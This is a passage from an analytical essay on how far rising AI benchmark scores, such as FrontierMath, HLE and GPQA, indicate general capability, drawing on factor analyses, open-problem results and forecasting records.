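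That is a serious reason to hide how Anthropic trains its models, but a weaker reason to hide plain scores, which reveal much less about method. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

Even a developer's general statements can be more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report. The public version described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Neither version was false, but a reader of the public one would probably have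 guessed a lower number.

Pretraining loss is a useful disclosure because it covers an unreleased model. Mowshowitz notes a further gap in OpenAI's chart between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model, but nobody can convert that gap into a benchmark score. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which outsiders do not have, and figures from other laboratories are hard to compare because models divide text into tokens differently. Loss also does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over roughly the same years, the best GPQA scores rose from 39% to 93%.

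Outsiders can't check when a laboratory first measured a score, how many versions it tested before choosing one, or what a shelved model would have scored. They also can't tell which of Anthropic's codenamed models, if any, later became products. They can check the mathematics model's proofs without access to the model, especially the many that OpenAI published in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. But the 722 manuscripts are claimed successes, and outsiders can't work out the model's success rate without knowing how many problems it tried.

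## How much a rising score tells us

A rise on one benchmark is only weak evidence that AI models have become more capable in general, because the rise could have several other causes. The evidence is much stronger when the same models also improve on unrelated tasks whose answers they could not have learned. The clearest tests of this came from mathematics in 2026, after models had solved nearly all of FrontierMath and started on problems that no mathematician had solved.

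### Five explanations for a rise

When a new model beats the frontier score, it may be better at many kinds of work, or only at this kind of question. The tester may also have changed the setup, the answers may have leaked, or the organisers may have revised the questions. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each predicts other results besides the higher score.

| Explanation | What else it predicts |
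|---|---|
| Broad gain in ability | Scores also rise on unrelated tasks |
| Gain on this kind of question only | Scores rise on new questions of the same kind, but hardly at all elsewhere |
| Changed test setup | The gain shrinks when old and new models take the test under the same setup |
| Contamination | The gain is smaller on an equally hard held-out set |
| Changed question set | Older models' scores jump too when testers rerun them on the new questions |

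Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should move someone from one explanation towards another. For broad gain against narrow gain, it is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation under broad gain ÷ chance under narrow gain)

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a rise on public questions has a 0.9 chance of happening if models have improved broadly, and a 0.6 chance if they have improved only on this kind of question. The rise then multiplies the odds of broad gain by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and a reader who started at 50% would go to 60%. Now suppose the models improve on unrelated held-out tests as well, and that the chance of seeing both rises is 0.9 under broad gain but 0.1 under narrow gain. Together the two rises multiply the odds by 9, which takes the same reader from 50% to 90%. A sceptic who started at 25% would reach 33% after the public rise alone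 and 75% after both. (The 9 already includes the public rise, so multiplying by 1.5 as well would count it twice.)

The same formula shows why selective reporting makes a rising score less informative. If a developer runs ten tests and announces only those on which its model improved, readers will see a rise whether the gain is broad or narrow. The probability of seeing a rise is then close to 1 in both cases, so the announcement should hardly change anyone's estimate of how broad the gain is.

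The multiplier of 9 is high mainly because of the 0.1, the assumed chance that a narrow gain also shows up on other tests. That figure is reasonable only if the other tests are really different. If they are also famous exams that developers prepare for, the chance might be 0.5, and the multiplier would fall to 1.8.

### Whether benchmarks rise together

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that Charles Spearman explained with a single factor of general intelligence. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks for the same pattern in language models. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic),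 MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond.

Krakauer first rescaled the scores so that each benchmark varied by the same amount. He then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the five scores that captures the most variation between models. With a large sample of models, this sum, called the first component, would capture about 20% of the variation if the benchmarks were uncorrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. It captured 90%, compared with 40–60% in typical sets of human tests.

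Much of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Scores on any two benchmarks will therefore correlate across models from different years, much as height and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on how much better or worse each model did than its release date would predict. The first component still captured 77%. That figure may be slightly too high, because scores tend to rise along curves, and subtracting a straight line leaves some of the shared trend in the data. But models that were unusually good for their date on one of these exams clearly tended to be unusually good on the others.

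The "fall" in the title is less certain. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer thinks laboratories had begun to specialise. But each group has only seven models, and some of the older tests were approaching their ceilings, where the remaining differences between models are mostly noise. That noise would lower the correlations even if no laboratory had specialised.

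Krakauer also tested for a second factor and found none, but the test could hardly have detected one. The five rescaled benchmarks have a total variance of 5, and the first component accounts for 4.5. That leaves 0.5 for all the other components combined, but the second component alone had to reach about 1.5 to pass the test.

He also reports that models give up some skills to gain others, but his evidence for this is largely a product of the method. After he removed the first component, most correlations between benchmarks turned negative, averaging −0.24. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in that component, what remains of each model's five scores must sum to about zero, which alone forces the average correlation to around −0.25. MATH and GPQA Diamond still rose and fell together, however, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are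 partly separate skills.

The analysis, which doesn't cover HLE or FrontierMath, supports the idea behind combined scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, that models' exam results have a great deal in common, but it can't show why. Krakauer points out that models learn from overlapping data and that laboratories optimise for known benchmarks, so one training effort could raise all five scores at once. A rise on GPQA Diamond that comes with a rise on MATH is therefore worth closer to the 1.8 in the example than to the 9. A stronger test has to use work that doesn't look like an exam.

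### From FrontierMath to unsolved problems

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, the research-level set. In the same month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Astra had solved two of 68 open problems, or 3%.

Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, posed or studied all of the problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 that he considered difficult and interesting from about 650 that were still unsolved. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a problem qualified only if a human who solved it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

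A score can fall from 98% on Tier 4 problems to 3% on Erdős problems because the tasks differ. The author of a Tier 4 problem already knows the answer, so the problem can be solved, probably with established methods. Mathematicians have worked on most of the Erdős problems for decades without success, and some may need new ideas.

The form of the answer differs too. On Tier 4 the model submits a number or another mathematical object, which it might find by calculation or by spotting a pattern that it can't prove. On the Erdős problems it must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, so that a computer can check every step. A model that finds a correct argument gets no credit if it can't express it in Lean, and doing so can take an enormous amount of extra work. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, takes 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the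 Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof needs. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore warn that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

Two solutions are still informative. Nobody had solved these problems before, so Astra can't have copied the answers from its training data. The other models' failures also suggest that Astra is more able, though the official run is weak evidence by itself. If all five models were equally able, the chance that Astra would get both solutions would be about 4%, and the chance that any one model would get both would be about 20%.

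The repeated attempts are much more convincing. Epoch AI gave Astra further tries with larger budgets and varied setups. Astra solved one of the two problems in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. The other four models had failed on both. Astra also solved three more problems in some of its attempts, always for more than $300, so the official limit prevented some solutions. But it never solved the other 63 of the 68 problems, even though all the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run.

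Tier 4 scores could not have shown this difference between models, because Claude Fable 5 had scored 88%, only about four problems behind Astra. On HLE with tools, Claude Fable 5.1 leads Astra by nearly 8 points, even though Astra was the one that solved open problems.

A model that scores zero on this test may still be able to do original mathematics. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, in July 2026 and said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it. Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, also said that the public Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced for Astra in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that this claim still needs a like-for-like public comparison.

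Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions are in the large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month from an unreleased model. Such announcements usually omit how many problems the model was given, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that figure. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 major open problems and claims results on 372 of them, or 9%. It counts 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems given. The claims are still provisional. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs.

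Nobody can say how much of the difference between 2 problems and 17 comes from a better model and how much from larger budgets or proofs in ordinary language. Success rates on major open problems were between 3% and 9%, while scores on research-level exam questions were close to 100%. Because a benchmark percentage is a share of that benchmark's questions, reading it as a share of the field would be a mistake.

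### The case against reading much into FrontierMath

The LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, from about March 2025, gave an early warning of this gap. It was written by a former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), who had been alarmed when OpenAI announced a score of 25% for o3. Epoch's Elliot Glazer had told him that he expected a model with that score to win IMO gold easily.

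Then o3-mini scored 32% in OpenAI's own test, and the author could try it himself. As far as he knew, it couldn't solve any recent IMO problem. On a Hungarian school competition that requires proofs, he judged it about as good as the country's best eighth-grader.

He blamed FrontierMath's format, which requires answers that a computer can check. He had learned from setting competition problems that it is surprisingly hard to write a creative problem whose answer is a number. Such problems often reward people who recognise a known technique and then calculate without mistakes. He also noticed that o3-mini had done nearly as well on the supposedly hardest problems as on the whole set, and suspected that a similar share of problems at every level happened to need few ideas. If so, a future score of 60% could come from a model comparable to a slightly better schoolchild or to a capable researcher,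 and outsiders who couldn't see the problems couldn't tell which. He thought a model with narrow skills was nearly as likely to get a high score as a good mathematician.

He had tested o3-mini through the ordinary chat interface, without the long reasoning behind OpenAI's 32%. This weakens his argument, as he noted in the post after Glazer replied, but customers had only the ordinary version, so his doubts about the product were sound.

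He recommended testing models on proofs instead, and later results from such tests have weakened his case. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. In October 2026 thirty expert reviewers graded anonymised written proofs of ten such problems. Astra solved seven for a total of $36, and a more elaborate system built on Astra solved nine for $1,888, according to First Proof (2026). Astra, which had nearly completed FrontierMath, could therefore write proofs too, but its citations were judged adequate in only four of its ten solutions.

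The post was right about o3-mini, and anyone who took the 25% as a sign of IMO gold would have been wrong about the models then on sale. But the post was too pessimistic about where rising FrontierMath scores would lead. The post's question about what 60% would mean also has a partial answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% on the old Tiers 1–3, where faulty answer keys kept scores below about 57%. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Abhishek Saha, a mathematics professor in London, spent a day using that model on routine work that would previously have taken him weeks.

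The same First Proof round gives the best example of benchmark gains that did not carry over. Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot AI released in the summer of 2026, made major errors in every solution it submitted. Reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Yet Epoch had found open models to be only about four months behind closed ones on general benchmarks. This was one system on ten problems, and its scaffold may have hurt its performance, but we would expect this result if some of the open models' gains were confined to familiar tests.

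### The forecast record

Some people take a surprising rise in scores as a sign that AI is advancing faster than anyone thought. Comparing the scores with earlier forecasts is a rough way to check this, although most of the well-known forecasts were vague.

HLE's organisers made one in the preprint of their paper, where they called it "plausible" that models could exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Whether they were right depends on which score counts:

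- On all the questions and without tools, the best model released in 2025 was Gemini 3 Pro with 38.3%, nearly 12 points short.
- On the text-only questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4%, or 48.2% after Alibaba's researchers corrected the answer key.
- xAI had already reported 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, in a setup that may have included tools. Search and code added 8 points for one later model and 17 for another, so a late-2025 model with good tools could well have passed 50%.

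On the strictest reading, the forecast was about four months early, since Anthropic reported 56.8% without tools in April 2026. That is a small error for a benchmark whose scores started below 10%. But the forecast used the word "plausible" instead of giving a probability, which makes it hard to judge. The miss would count little against a forecast of a 30% chance, but a forecast of 90% would have been clearly overconfident.

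Other forecasters have been too cautious. In Scale AI's launch announcement for HLE, Dan Hendrycks recalled that when he released the MATH benchmark in 2021, the best model scored under 10% and few people predicted scores above 90% within three years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

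These errors show that scores rose faster than many informed people expected, but a forecaster can underestimate scores and still overestimate what they mean. Glazer was surprised by o3's 25%, then expected far too much from a model with that score. Someone who has underestimated benchmark progress should therefore raise their forecast for the next benchmark substantially, and their forecast for work outside benchmarks by less.

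### General progress or better test-taking

The best argument that fast-rising scores show general progress is that models kept succeeding as the tests changed. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that OpenAI's researchers celebrated about five years ago when a model scored 55% on school arithmetic, where a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Models then passed school exams, competitions and research-level questions, and went on to problems without known answers. Leaks or preparation could explain success on any one of the tests, but they are unlikely to explain success on all of them, and they can't explain correct proofs of statements that nobody had proved.

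Mathematicians' own experience supports this. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that the models are dramatically changing how people do mathematical research. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem that the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers had already spent considerable time on. People are more likely to talk about striking successes, so such accounts are selective, but these mathematicians are good judges of whether the models really helped.

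Others think that rising scores mostly reflect better test-taking. They include the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and the cognitive scientists Katherine Collins and Joshua Tenenbaum. The strongest version of this view doesn't assume cheating. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that, with enough training data, a developer can improve a system's skill at a task without making it better at reasoning about new ones. Expert-written benchmarks are especially susceptible to this because they consist of self-contained questions with short, checkable answers, and a developer can produce large amounts of practice material in that form. In a 2024 study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found a strong common factor in the models' scores, but they preferred to call it achievement, which is closer to accumulated knowledge than to the ability to handle new problems.

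Proofs of open problems are hard to reconcile with this view, unless test-taking includes doing original mathematics. A narrower version fits the evidence better. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, praised Astra's results but argued that mathematics is a special case. According to eWeek's summary of his argument, models can get right-or-wrong feedback and unlimited synthetic practice in mathematics, but not in cancer research, military strategy or most everyday decisions. The successes on Erdős problems and First Proof don't rebut this objection, because they are all in mathematics.

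HLE's organisers take a position between these two. They wrote in their preprint that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and knowledge of cutting-edge science, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do autonomous research. That distinction has held up well. The difference between Astra's results on Tier 4 and on the Erdős problems reflects the difference between closed and open questions. The term "expert-level" may concede too much, since it suggests a human professional, and a model can know obscure facts in a hundred subjects while lacking a specialist's judgement in any of them.

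Astra could solve important open problems while still missing over 40% of HLE's questions, even with tools. A middling HLE score therefore doesn't rule out research ability, although the organisers are right that a high score doesn't prove it.

### Which results should change a reader's mind

Readers have good reason to raise their estimate of a model's ability a lot when it solves problems without known answers, within a budget fixed in advance, and the testers report every failure. The next models to attempt the Erdős problems will provide such a test. Solutions to 17 of them may now enter training data, so the 51 still open at the end of October will make the better test. Solving five of those at $300 each would be strong evidence of further progress in mathematics. Comparable success in biology or economics would count for even more, because it would answer Marcus's objection. A result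 can also justify a much lower estimate, as when a model with excellent public scores fails on new problems in the same subject.

A ten-point rise on HLE or another unsaturated benchmark should slightly raise a reader's estimate of the new model's ability, provided that an independent tester ran the old and new models under the same setup. Gains on several well-known benchmarks at once are somewhat stronger evidence, but not several times stronger, because those scores tend to rise together. Reports from specialists who use a model every day are also modest evidence, and they are more useful when they describe failures as well as successes.

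Some results should not change a reader's view of AI ability. Examples include a rise from 3% to 5% on a newly screened benchmark, a one-problem lead on a set of 41, and a record set with a new harness or a corrected answer key when older models were not rerun. If a laboratory starts publishing its scores sooner after measuring them, the public learns the results earlier, but the models are no better.
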